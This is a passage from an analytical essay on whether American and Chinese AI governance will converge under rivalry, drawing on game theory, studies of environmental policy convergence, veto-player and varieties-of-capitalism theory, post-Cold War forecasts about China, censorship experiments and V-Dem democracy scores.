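Abiri's argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, each government either keeps its safety rules or drops them. A government that drops them alone gains a lead worth L = 3, and its rival loses 3. Each government that drops its rules also creates dangers that lower both countries' payoffs by r = 2, since cyberattacks and pathogens cross borders. If both drop their rules, neither gets a lead. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

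| | China keeps its rules | China drops its rules |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps its rules** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
| **US drops its rules** | 1, −5 | −4, −4 |

The United States is better off by 1 if it drops its rules, whatever China does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if China keeps its rules, and −4 instead of −5 if China drops them. China's position is the same, so both drop their rules and get −4, when keeping them would have given both 0. The gain from dropping the rules is always L − r, so the trap exists only while the lead (L) is worth more than the danger a government creates for itself (r).

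Abiri argues that the lead is worth little. He disputes that it lasts, that safety rules slow developers much, and that getting ahead without them makes a country safer. If he is right and L is only 1, a government that drops its rules while its rival keeps them gets −1 instead of 0. If its rival drops them, it gets −4 by dropping its own and −3 by keeping them. Each government would then do better to keep its rules whatever the other did, so they would not need a treaty.

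He cites Stanford's AI Index to support the claim that leads are short. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. American companies raised $109 billion in private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China.

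The exam result is less impressive than it looks, because scores bunch together once all the good models answer most questions correctly. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, May 2026) still put American companies ahead at the frontier. A lead of a few months can last for years if the leader keeps renewing it. Supporters of racing can fairly reply that a few months' head start in finding software flaws is worth having every time.

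If L is large, inspections can still get the two governments out of the trap. Suppose they agree on a penalty of 4 for dropping the rules. A government gains 1 by dropping them, so each will keep them as long as inspectors have more than a one in four chance of catching a violation.

Repetition can work without any penalty. Suppose each government keeps its rules until the other drops them, and then drops its own for good. Cheating gains 1 now and costs 4 in every later round. If a government values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff today, it will keep its rules when

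4δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/5

This requirement is easy to meet, but it assumes that each side soon notices cheating and that there will be later rounds. Officials who believe that the first country to build a superhuman AI wins permanently do not expect later rounds.

### What happened with environmental rules

Environmental policy is a good test of whether competition leads governments to remove rules, because pollution limits cost factories money and the records go back decades. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, compared 40 policies in 24 industrialised countries in 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000. Most of the countries were European, but the sample also included the United States, Japan and Mexico. It did not include China. They recorded whether each country had each policy and, where possible, which instrument it used and how strict the limit was.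 They then scored the similarity of each of the 276 pairs of countries from 0 to 1.

Average similarity rose from 0.04 in 1970 to 0.56 in 2000. It was higher for whether a policy existed (0.65) than for how strict it was (0.33). The rules also became much stricter over the thirty years, the opposite of a race to the bottom.

Holzinger and colleagues then examined which pairs of countries converged most in each decade. Pairs that joined the same binding agreements converged more, and common membership of the European Union added about 3 percentage points per decade (with a standard error of 1.6). Pairs that communicated more also converged more, with communication measured by how long both countries had belonged to the same international organisations and how much contact those organisations involved. Trade between the two countries made no detectable difference (a coefficient of 0.69 with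 a standard error of 0.61), even for product and factory standards, where competition ought to matter most. Communication can produce convergence on its own. For example, no international law required limits on heavy metals in industrial waste water, yet these limits became stricter and more alike, partly because countries such as Hungary copied Germany's.

When neither country in a pair had a policy, Holzinger and colleagues counted the two as dissimilar, because there was nothing to compare. The formula |U − C| instead treats two absences as a perfect match. Under that formula, their figures for each policy imply that pairs matched in having or lacking a policy in about 84% of cases in 1970, 67% in 1990 and 73% in 2000. By this count, the countries diverged for twenty years, as some adopted policies before others, and then partly converged. The United States ended with 17 of the 40 policies,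 the fewest of any country. A comparison of American and Chinese AI rules that starts when neither country had many will also have to choose how to score shared absences, and that choice could reverse the answer.

Holzinger and colleagues warn against generalising from a field that started almost from nothing in the 1970s, and they note that competition seems to drive tax policy. They also suspect that governments saw competition coming and signed agreements to prevent it. If so, competition did have an effect, through treaties. Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) support this in a follow-up with data to 2005, which found a race to the top and a search for common rules when competition was imminent. Neither study rules out a race to the bottom in enforcement, since both covered the policies governments adopted, not how firmly they applied them.

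The United States and China have little of what made environmental policies converge. International statements on AI are mostly voluntary, and in Abiri's reading the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which both countries signed, commits its signatories only to meet again. Contact between researchers is also thinner than it appears. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) analysed almost two million AI papers. Joint papers and citations between the two countries grew from 2000 to 2021, but fell further and further below the number expected if neither country favoured particular partners. The study covers scientists, not regulators, and its data end before ChatGPT's release, but it suggests that ideas about AI pass between the two countries less freely than ideas about water pollution passed between Hungary and Germany.

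### Rivals that choose to differ

Competitors don't always copy each other. A company that can't beat the market leader often sells something else. The same reasoning applies to open and closed models, where each strategy works better because the other side has chosen the opposite one. The leader earns most by keeping its best model closed and charging for access. A developer some months behind can't charge much for a weaker model, so it may gain more by giving the weights away, which wins users and lowers the price the leader can charge.

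Wong and Fedasiuk describe a similar split in diplomacy. Washington has preferred light regulation and distrusted multilateral bodies, while Beijing proposed some kind of global AI governance plan every year from 2023 to 2025. In 2025 Beijing also filed 505 proposals with the two main international standards organisations, many of them on AI and the internet. Chinese open-weight models are also spreading abroad. Wong and Fedasiuk worry that countries that buy Chinese equipment will adopt Chinese-style rules too, and that American companies will then have to censor their models or leave those markets.

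Rivals can also define themselves against each other. OpenAI has contrasted "American-led AI" with an autocratic kind built by the Chinese Communist Party. Once politicians talk this way, any rule that resembles a Chinese one becomes harder to defend in Washington, even if it would work. Officials in Beijing may likewise not want to seem to follow an American model. On this view, the more intense the rivalry gets, the further apart the two regimes should move.

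A defender of Waltz would reply that differences last only while they don't put either country at a disadvantage. When Chinese open-weight models began to win users, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed open models, and OpenAI released two of its own the next month. This looks like a response to a competitor's success, although it concerns what companies release more than how governments regulate them. Defenders of the reply can also dismiss any lasting difference by saying that the disadvantage isn't yet large enough. They need to name the loss that would force a change, and accept that they were wrong if the loss comes and the difference remains.

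Wong and Fedasiuk argue that Washington is already losing influence by staying out of the bodies that write international AI standards, and they want it to take part because Beijing does. If the United States follows that advice, rivalry will have made the two governments more alike, since both will use standards bodies as a tool of diplomacy. Their purposes would still differ, because Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington there partly to stop the spread of Chinese censorship rules.

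## The argument that political systems keep the two apart

A government that adopts a rival's tool still has to fit it into its own political system. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Those who expect lasting differences between the United States and China argue that politics largely settles that decision, because earlier choices are hard to abandon, rulers protect their own position, and the two systems give veto power to very different people.

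### Old choices and rulers' interests

Path dependence means that past choices make later ones easier or harder. A government picks a way of regulating, perhaps for reasons that soon stop applying. Officials then build careers around it, companies hire lawyers who understand it, and judges decide cases that other judges cite. This makes switching harder, so the first approach can survive long after a better one appears.

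China built its chatbot rules on existing ones. In 2018 the CAC began to require security assessments of online services that could sway public opinion, and in 2022 it set up a registry of recommendation algorithms. When chatbots arrived, it applied both requirements to them. American officials also used the rules they already had. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare the American result to "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that make every later change to a program harder. They argue that the United States governs frontier AI through laws written for other industries and never dealt with the problems of the data, cloud and app-store markets that AI depends on. They want Congress to fix these underlying problems and create an expert agency.

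Congress could do that, so path dependence only makes change harder. The effort usually seems worthwhile only in an emergency. In *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) note that the United States created a unified Defense Department after the Second World War and the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of 2001. They see no comparable urgency in the contest with China, which has built up gradually.

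Rulers may also resist a change that would make the country richer if it would make them weaker. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used this idea to explain why the Russian and Austrian monarchies were slow to allow railways and factories in the early nineteenth century. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler values his position at the income he controls multiplied by his chance of keeping power. With an income of 100 and a 95% chance, his position is worth 95. A reform that raises his income to 110 but lowers his chance to 85% would reduce that value to 93.5, so he refuses it. If a rival's growing strength would cut his chance to 80% unless he reforms, refusing would leave him with only 80, so he reforms. The Russian monarchy made a similar choice after losing the Crimean War. Rivalry can therefore make an autocrat accept a technology he dislikes, but he will look for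 the version that weakens his control least.

Beijing's handling of its 2023 rules fits this account, since it dropped blanket licensing but kept censorship. Bradford and colleagues quote the political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro, who thinks the Party would not trade a little control for a little more innovation. AI may also strengthen autocrats by helping them watch their citizens, which would give them less reason to fear it. Elected politicians want to keep power too, but they need votes and campaign money, so they protect other things. The University of Turku account attributes the lack of federal AI legislation partly to lobbying by technology companies.

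### Who can block a decision

The political scientist George Tsebelis used the term "veto player" for anyone who must agree before a policy can change. In *Veto Players* (2002), he argued that policy changes less when there are more of these players and their preferences are further apart. If each of n players agrees to a proposal with probability p, independently of the others, it passes with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.8, a single player passes 80% of proposals and five players pass about 33%. Repealing a law requires the same agreement, so laws that pass tend to last.

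A federal AI statute needs the approval of the House, the Senate and usually the president, and courts can strike it down. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the House's ten-year ban on state AI rules. In December 2025 the president turned to an executive order, which he can issue without anyone else's consent but which carries less legal weight than a statute. Olivier Sylvain, a law professor interviewed in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (Hendrix, 2025), expected the order to fail in court. The number of veto players depends on the route a president takes, which helps to explain why federal AI policy contains so few statutes and so many executive orders.

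In China, the Party leadership can overrule any ministry, court or company. Bradford and colleagues give the example of rare earth minerals, which the government declared state property and put under one giant firm. They add that a leadership without formal checks has trouble correcting its own mistakes.

Chinese policymaking is much less orderly below the top leadership. The University of Turku account finds that involving several departments in oversight can cause friction and raise companies' compliance costs. *Techno-Federalism* (2025), an article on the AI race, describes how central, local and market power interact, which the usual picture of two unified rivals leaves out. Chinese cities have their own budgets and their own AI companies to promote, and they can delay carrying out orders from Beijing. But no city can successfully sue the Party leadership, whereas California often sues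 the federal government.

Having many veto players is also different from companies being able to refuse government demands. Five veto players may stop Congress from passing an AI law, but a company facing a demand from an existing agency needs only one of them, an independent court, to take its side.

### Institutions that come in sets

Political systems may also resist change because their parts depend on one another. Hall and Soskice made this argument about rich capitalist economies in their 2001 chapter *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism*. In liberal market economies, such as the United States and Britain, firms deal with workers and investors mainly through competitive markets and formal contracts. In coordinated market economies, such as Germany and Japan, they rely more on long-term relationships.

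Hall and Soskice call two institutions complementary if the presence of one increases the returns from the other. German investors knew a firm well enough to finance it through a bad year, so it could keep its skilled workers. Those workers therefore had good reason to learn skills that only their industry used. American investors looked at current profits, so American firms needed to be able to lay people off. The table gives invented values for how well each combination works.

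| | Easy layoffs | Long-term employment |
|---|---|---|
| **Investors who want profits now** | 4 | 1 |
| **Patient investors** | 2 | 4 |

A country in the top left corner falls from 4 to 1 if it adopts only long-term employment, and to 2 if it changes only its investors. Changing both at once is difficult and only returns it to 4. Tinbergen's prediction of convergence depends on there being a single best set of institutions, but here two sets are equally good.

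The economic record gives this some support. From 1961 to 1973, the coordinated economies grew faster, at 5.1% a year against 4.3% for the liberal ones. From 1985 to 1998, the liberal economies grew faster, at 3.2% against 2.3%. When a rising currency made their exports more expensive, British firms tended to raise prices abroad and protect their profits, while German firms held prices and protected their market share.

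Hall and Soskice therefore expected global competition to produce widespread deregulation in liberal economies and much less in coordinated ones. They used union membership as evidence. It averaged 39% in the liberal group and 49% in the coordinated group between 1950 and 1973, and 34% and 57% by 1985–92, so the gap grew from 10 points to 23. But membership fell in some coordinated economies, including Japan, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and German membership has dropped a long way since. Hall and Soskice also expected companies to move particular activities to countries whose institutions suited those activities, as Nissan did when it put design facilities in California and General Motors did when it put an engine plant in Düsseldorf. Such moves can strengthen national differences, because the firms then want to keep the institutions they came for.

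They left China out, so only their reasoning carries over to AI governance. American lawsuits against AI companies depend on lawyers who work for a share of the winnings, rules that force companies to hand over internal documents, and judges whom the government can't dismiss. China would gain little by copying any one of these alone. The CAC's registry matters to companies because the regulator can have an unregistered service taken down and a court is unlikely to stop it. An American registry without that power would add paperwork but have little other effect.

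*Institutional complementarities in the dynamic comparative analysis of capitalism*, a later critique, argues that institutions are political compromises made in particular historical conditions and shouldn't be treated like inputs to production. This seems right for AI, where nobody designed either country's regime for efficiency. It also makes the sets of institutions look less permanent, since a compromise can collapse when one side weakens, even if the institutions work well together. Critics often complained that the original theory neglected change, and Hall and Thelen extended it in response in *Institutional change in varieties of capitalism*.

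### Bradford's three models

Columbia law professor Anu Bradford published the best-known classification of digital regulation in *Digital Empires* (2023). She calls the American model market-driven, the Chinese one state-driven and the European one rights-driven, terms she also uses in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*. The American model gives companies freedom to innovate and protects free speech. ProMarket's *Digital Empires* (2024) credits it with nurturing technology companies and lists risks to fundamental rights and democracy among its drawbacks. The Chinese government seeks technological dominance, social harmony and control over its citizens. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, found much the same three approaches in official documents from 2017 to 2024.

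In Financial Nigeria's *Anu Bradford on Big Tech, AI, digital regulation, and more*, the interviewer notes that Bradford's book says the Chinese model contains elements of the American and European ones. China's 2021 law on personal information, for instance, borrowed a good deal from European data protection law, but it restrains companies far more than it restrains the police.

A classification also doesn't explain why countries would stay in their categories. Bradford's later work explains this better, though not all of it fits together. In one talk, Bradford said the American model gives governments a "trivial role" and leaves AI governance to the companies. That describes consumer chatbots better than advanced chips, since the US government decides which foreigners may buy the chips. In an August 2025 essay that The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reprinted, she argued that Trump can remove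 rules at home but can't free American companies from the rules of foreign markets, above all the European Union's. Companies from both countries could then follow similar European rules even if neither government changed its own.

She has also argued that strict digital regulation does not explain why Europe's technology industry lags behind America's, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*. If she is right, a country can regulate as strictly as it prefers without falling far behind, so competition puts less pressure on it to copy others. However, her evidence is about Europe, and Chinese regulation restricts different things.

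The article with Li and Waxman supplies the mechanisms that the three models lack. It examines the contest over advanced chips, in which the United States, China and the European Union all use subsidies, export controls and limits on foreign investment. Washington relies heavily on export controls because Congress has already given the president the power to impose them, while subsidies need continuing political support. Beijing relies on state-led investment. American chipmakers lobby against controls that lose them Chinese customers, which benefits Beijing, while Chinese firms mostly follow their government.

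Laws on economic retaliation show a similar difference. Perry World House's *Engineering Competition* describes how Beijing wrote its countermeasures against foreign governments and companies into statute but kept political discretion over their use. Someone counting statutes would conclude that China was becoming more like the United States, although the statutes did little to constrain officials.

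### Two versions of the argument

In the strong version of the argument, even the tools will stay different. In the weak version, the tools may converge, and only their purpose and who controls them will stay different. The chip study supports the weak version and is evidence against the strong one.

Evidence from other areas already weakens the strong version of this argument. China requires labels on AI-generated content, and various American states have proposed similar rules. Both national governments test models before release. A defender can count only binding national rules, on which the two countries remain far apart, but has to choose that standard before looking at the results.

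The weak version is harder to test, because its supporters can dismiss any similarity as a shared tool and can find a difference between any two purposes by describing them closely enough. The argument can also become circular. If "democracy" partly means that companies can defy the government, then companies in democracies can do so by definition. It is better to define the political system by something outside AI, such as whether leaders can lose office in an election and whether they can dismiss judges who rule against them. Whether AI companies can refuse a government demand is then a separate question that the definition doesn't settle.

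With the systems defined like that, and still different, the following evidence would refute each claim.

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Strong version: the tools stay different | Both countries adopt the same tools, with the same legal force, and keep them for five years or more |
| Weak version: control stays different | American AI companies routinely obey demands that have no legal basis, under presidents of both parties, and courts give them no help; or Chinese companies defeat central regulators in court and suffer no punishment |
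| Weak version: purpose stays different | American regulators keep models off the market for their political content, or the CAC stops doing so |

A July 2025 order already requires federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral models. This is a small step towards the evidence described in the last row, though companies can still sell other models to everyone else.

Counting refusals is also misleading because a company that expects to lose won't refuse. If companies object to none of a hundred demands, the demands may have been reasonable or the companies may have been afraid. The informative cases are those where obeying was expensive and the company had a plausible legal argument against the demand.

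### If American institutions are changing

The main objection to both versions is that political systems can change, and if the American system comes to work like China's, it can't keep the two regimes apart. *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China's Rise* (Milhaupt) describes several deals from the summer of 2025. The US government took a 10% stake in Intel and a "golden share" (a small shareholding with special rights) in US Steel, and arranged to take part of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue in exchange for easing export restrictions. Congress had approved none of these deals, and nobody had challenged them in court when Milhaupt wrote. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), two leading American models went offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. Some democracy indices have also lowered the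 American score.

The deals also count against a forecast that Bradford and colleagues had made only months earlier. They judged that fears of the United States becoming like China were "overblown", because free-market beliefs and Congress would hold back state intervention, though they called Trump's agenda a "major wildcard". They doubted that competition over chips would overcome these older constraints in the long run, and a single summer can't disprove that.

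Defenders can reply that one president's conduct has changed, but the means of reversing it have changed less quickly. Milhaupt's own complaint depends on those means. He notes that a 2018 statute bars the government from charging fees for export licences, so an American company has grounds to sue before judges the president cannot dismiss. Earlier rivalries also had mixed effects. Jia (2023), in *American Law in New Global Conflict*, cites historians who found that the Second World War left Americans with a much larger and more intrusive government, as well as work showing that fear of foreign totalitarianism made civil liberties law more suspicious of the state and more reliant on courts.

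But the companies didn't sue, which weakens this reply. Milhaupt thinks Trump's treatment of universities and law firms had frightened them, and a right to sue doesn't protect companies that are too afraid to use it. Elections are better evidence that the two systems differ. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith, Klaassen and Klonick (2026) think tougher oversight could follow. No opposition can win control of China's legislature. But if Democrats in Congress, or a later Democratic president, keep the company stakes and make similar deals, the change in the American system will look lasting.

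Defenders can also retreat to a conditional claim, that control over AI will differ for as long as the political systems do. This is easier to defend, but it becomes a forecast only with an estimate of how likely the systems are to stay different. Suppose that chance is 80% over ten years. Suppose also that control over AI has a 90% chance of differing if the systems still differ, and a 30% chance if they don't. The overall chance that control will differ is then

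0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

Someone who fully agrees about how political systems shape AI governance, but puts the chance of those systems staying different at only 50%, gets 0.60.

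## What happened to the convergence predictions after 1990

Conditions were most favorable for convergence after the Cold War ended. China and the former Soviet republics were importing Western technology and legal advice, and no rival bloc discouraged them. Tinbergen had expected East and West to meet in a mixed economy, but the best-known forecasts made between 1989 and 2010 were that China would become more like the West while the West changed little.

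### Three forecasts

Fukuyama (1989), in *Have We Reached the End of History?*, rejected the theory that capitalism and socialism would converge and saw instead "an unabashed victory of economic and political liberalism". He meant mainly a victory of ideas. Communist governments might survive for a long time, but nobody would still believe that they represented a higher form of society. In the long run, liberalism would shape the material world too, though he set no date for this. He also denied that free markets inevitably produce liberal politics, because he thought both depended on what people already believed.

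He was more specific about China. More than 20,000 Chinese students were in Western countries, almost all of them children of the elite, and he found it hard to believe that they would come home and be content for China to be the only country in Asia untouched by democracy. He called the Beijing student protests of December 1986 the start of inevitable and mounting pressure for political change. He gave the lecture in February 1989. Protests for political change followed that spring, and in June the army killed demonstrators around Tiananmen Square.

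President Bill Clinton made the most famous forecast on 8 March 2000, in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*. He wanted Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations so that American companies would benefit when China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). CFR Education's *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* describes the speech as the clearest statement of his theory that economic integration would liberalise Chinese politics over time.

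Clinton described several ways trade would change Chinese politics. Foreign competition would shrink the state firms that had been "employer, landlord, shopkeeper, and nanny" to most Chinese people, leaving the Party with fewer ways to control them. People who could realise their ambitions at work would want more say in public life. An international body would review some of Beijing's decisions. The internet would spread faster than officials could contain it. Chinese internet addresses had gone from 2 million to 9 million in a year, and he compared a crackdown to trying "to nail Jell-O to the wall".

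Clinton hedged most of his predictions about how WTO membership would change China. In his speech of 8 March, he said membership would not create a free society overnight or guarantee reform. His main claim was that trade would move China further in the right direction than rejection would. A week earlier, in *President Clinton March 1 Remarks on China WTO/NTR Debate*, he had said that nobody knew what China would be like in 20 years. But he did not hedge one claim in the 8 March speech, that economic innovation and political empowerment "will inevitably go hand in hand".

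The political scientist Edward Steinfeld made a more careful argument in *Playing Our Game* (2010), which Evans (2012) reviewed in *China and the Global Order*. In his account, companies had split design, components and assembly among firms in many countries, and a Chinese manufacturer that wanted a place in the chain had to follow its customers' rules. The Chinese government then had to supply the courts, contracts and labour laws that made this possible. Steinfeld called the result "institutional outsourcing", which he defined as "ceding to a third party the power to define key societal rules". The third parties were mostly Western companies.

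Steinfeld repairs a weak point in the theory of the 1960s, which never explained well why a government with ill-fitting institutions would have to change them. In his account, the pressure comes from foreign buyers, who can take their orders to Mexico or Indonesia. He also had substantial evidence. The work unit, which had given city dwellers a job, a home and a clinic, had gone. Labour law now protected individuals through contracts instead of protecting a class, and the Party admitted entrepreneurs. He expected China to follow Taiwan and South Korea towards democracy, and thought its authoritarian government was making itself obsolete.

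Evans admired the research but doubted its conclusion. He objected that a leadership can reverse its own opening, and that Chinese institutions might be adapting to foreign demands without being transformed by them. Another book he reviewed, by Rosemary Foot and Andrew Walter, compared Chinese and American behavior on five international issues, including climate change, nuclear weapons and financial regulation. Foot and Walter found that China's compliance with international norms was gradually rising, with exceptions, while America's showed no trend.

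### What China adopted and what it refused

Steinfeld was largely right about commercial law. China's Company Law of 1993 let state enterprises become shareholding companies with boards of directors. In 2001 the securities regulator told listed companies to give a third of their board seats to independent directors, an idea it took from Britain and the United States. After China joined the WTO that December, the central government revised some 2,300 laws and rules, by its own count, and cut the average tariff from 15.3% to 9.8% by 2010. China continued to borrow from foreign law under Xi. In 2021 a Guangzhou court used China's new version of the American class action to order Kangmei Pharmaceutical, which had falsified its accounts, to pay about 2.5 billion yuan to more than 50,000 investors.

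None of this gave anyone power over the Party. Shareholders can read the accounts of a listed oil company, but the Party still chooses who runs its state-owned parent. The courts that award damages to investors do not claim to be independent of the leadership. In January 2017 Zhou Qiang, then head of the Supreme People's Court, publicly told judges to resist judicial independence, which he called a mistaken Western idea.

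Clinton's record is mixed in a similar way. State firms laid off tens of millions of workers around the turn of the century, and most urban families now own their homes, so the Party did stop being everyone's employer and landlord. Internet use grew far beyond the numbers he cited, from about 22 million people at the end of 2000 to more than 1.1 billion in 2025. The expected political effects did not follow. China blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009. In 2013 an internal Party directive known as Document No. 9 warned officials against constitutional democracy, civil society and Western ideas of journalism. In 2018 the legislature removed the limit on presidential terms. Clinton had also cited elections in most of China's 900,000 villages as a first step, but the Party has since pressed for its own village secretaries to hold the elected post.

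The international review of Beijing's decisions worked for some years. China lost a number of WTO cases and usually changed the measure in question, at least on paper. But the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, a threat to this review that Clinton did not foresee.

The best evidence in his favour is from November 2022, when people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns and spread word of the protests by phone. Within weeks the government dropped most of the controls. The protesters had demanded a say and may have influenced the decision, although the virus was already spreading despite the lockdowns and the economy was suffering. Police later detained some of the protesters.

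### Two experiments on censorship

For Clinton's argument about the internet to hold, information has to get past the censors, people have to read it, it has to change their minds, and enough of them have to act together. Two experiments tested parts of this sequence.

In *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014), the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied what censors delete. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese social media sites and submitted about 1,200 posts. Some were about events that had drawn crowds, such as a village protest over land, and others were about news that involved no crowd. They randomly varied whether a post supported or attacked the government, then checked from computers around the world which posts appeared.

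The sites held roughly 40% of the posts for review and never published most of those. Posts about protests were censored much more often than posts about other events, even when they took the government's side. On other subjects, posts attacking officials were about as likely to survive as posts praising them. Censors let people complain, which helped the leadership learn which officials were performing badly, but stepped in when complaints might have helped people to gather. Someone who counted critical posts on the Chinese internet in 2013 could therefore have mistakenly concluded that free speech was spreading.

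King and his colleagues also set up a social media site and bought censorship software for it from a Chinese company. The company's support staff advised them to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users. This counts against the claim that innovation and political empowerment go together, since private firms were competing to sell better tools for control.

Their explanation of what censors look for may be too simple. Gallagher and Miller's *Who Not What* (2021) uses leaked records from the platform Weibo to argue that its censors paid particular attention to influential users, whatever they wrote about. Controls on criticism have also tightened since the experiment. Both points matter for judging how much complaint the Party allows, but neither suggests that it lost control.

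In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested the earlier steps. In a study of about 1,800 people, they gave randomly chosen students at two Beijing universities free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months from late 2015. They also temporarily encouraged some students to visit blocked Western news sites by paying them for correct answers to quizzes on stories there.

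Nearly half of the students who received only the tool never activated it, and almost none of the others used it to read foreign news. Free access alone barely changed what students knew or believed. But the students whom Chen and Yang encouraged to read foreign news kept reading it after the payments stopped, learned more about events that Chinese media had suppressed, trusted their government less and became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy.

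So the internet can do what Clinton hoped once people read it. Like most people, he assumed that the Chinese public wanted to read what the censors were hiding. Students at elite Beijing universities ought to have been among the most curious people in China, but few of them looked for it until someone gave them a reason. Censorship therefore doesn't have to be perfect, because a small inconvenience stops most people who are only mildly interested in getting around it. However, Chen and Yang mostly measured opinions and intentions, so their experiment can't show whether better-informed students would have organised anything.

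### Fifteen countries that began with one system

The former Soviet Union allows a test of the convergence predictions that China does not. In the mid-1980s all fifteen republics shared a constitution, a ruling party and a planning system. Their factories used Soviet equipment, and engineers in Riga and Tashkent had trained from similar textbooks. If technology and economic organisation determine politics, the republics' politics should have developed in roughly the same way after 1991.

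The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) in Gothenburg scores countries from 0 to 1 on a Liberal Democracy Index. The index combines the quality of elections with civil liberties, the rule of law, and checks on the executive by courts and the legislature. According to V-Dem, five or more experts typically rate each indicator that needs judgement. These are the 2025 scores from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

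| Country | Score | Country | Score | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 0.84 | Georgia | 0.28 | Russia | 0.06 |
| Latvia | 0.75 | Ukraine | 0.24 | Azerbaijan | 0.05 |
| Lithuania | 0.71 | Kyrgyzstan | 0.18 | Belarus | 0.04 |
| Moldova | 0.45 | Kazakhstan | 0.13 | Tajikistan | 0.04 |
| Armenia | 0.37 | Uzbekistan | 0.08 | Turkmenistan | 0.03 |

A single score would once have done for all of them. Now Estonia and Turkmenistan are 0.81 apart, which is most of the scale.

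The former Soviet republics differed in ways that make them hard to compare. Turkmenistan depends on gas and had little industry in 1991. The Baltic states had been independent between the world wars, and the Soviet Union ruled them for a much shorter time than it ruled Ukraine or Russia. Belarus and Lithuania, which are neighbours, make a fairer comparison. Belarus was one of the most industrial republics, with large refineries and factories that made trucks and tractors, yet it scores 0.04 and Lithuania scores 0.71. Minsk later developed a successful software industry, but the government still cut off most of the internet when crowds protested against the election result in August 2020.

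To join the European Union in 2004, Lithuania had to have independent courts and free elections. This fits the study of environmental policy by Holzinger and colleagues, in which binding agreements and EU membership made countries' policies more similar. But because Lithuania joined, the comparison can't separate the effects of its own history from the EU's influence. Either way, a shared industrial inheritance was not enough to keep the two countries alike.

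Taiwan and mainland China show the same pattern. Taiwan manufactures the world's most advanced chips and scores 0.70, while the mainland makes or buys much the same electronics and scores 0.04. A defender of the theory can answer that Taiwan was also a dictatorship until the late 1980s and that the mainland is merely behind. The post-Soviet countries are harder to explain by a delay, because several have become less democratic. IntelliNews' *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates* reports V-Dem's finding that Georgia's scores fell sharply between 2023 and 2025.

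### The American–Chinese gap on V-Dem's scale

V-Dem's index is the closest long-running measure of whether anyone can successfully refuse a government's demands, though it does not measure AI governance. The figures below for 1990 and 2000, and China's for 2012, are rounded. The American score for 2012 is from Pew Research Center's *Democracy indicators show a decline in America's standing in recent years*.

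| Year | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | about 0.8 | about 0.05 | about 0.75 |
| 2000 | about 0.8 | about 0.05 | about 0.75 |
| 2012 | 0.84 | about 0.05 | about 0.79 |
| 2025 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.53 |

During the two decades in which engagement was supposed to be working, the gap between the American and Chinese scores stayed about the same or grew slightly. It then shrank by about 0.26, entirely because the American score fell by 0.27. China's score may have slipped by about 0.01, which would have widened the gap. Small errors in the Chinese figures hardly matter here, because China's score has stayed below 0.1 throughout and cannot go below zero.

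V-Dem put the United States at 0.75 for 2024, so two thirds of the fall since 2012 happened in one year, 2025. Its experts gave lower ratings mainly for constraints on the executive, the rule of law and freedom of expression. Nord and colleagues report that the measure of legislative constraints fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over a century.

The index is less sensitive to legal reform in China than in the United States. V-Dem builds it from an electoral score E and a score L for legal and institutional checks:

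index = 0.25 E^1.585 + 0.25 L + 0.5 (E^1.585 × L)

The last term raises the index most for countries that score high on both E and L. In 2025 the United States had E = 0.74 and L = 0.75, and China had E = 0.07 and L = 0.14. If L rose by 0.2 in each country, the American index would gain about 0.11 and the Chinese only about 0.05, because China has almost no electoral democracy. L alone is therefore a better measure for someone who thinks the legal reforms Steinfeld describes deserve more credit, but the two countries are still 0.61 apart on it.

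The American figure warrants caution. V-Dem gives it a range of 0.51 to 0.62, even at a fairly modest level of confidence. In a commentary printed with Nord and colleagues' report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticise the report's "inflated language" and lack of attention to uncertainty, though they too call the American fall "the big story". Other political scientists distrust expert ratings in general. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) looked at more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose, and found little sign of a worldwide decline. V-Dem rescores election indicators only in election years, so these numbers don't yet reflect the November 2026 elections.

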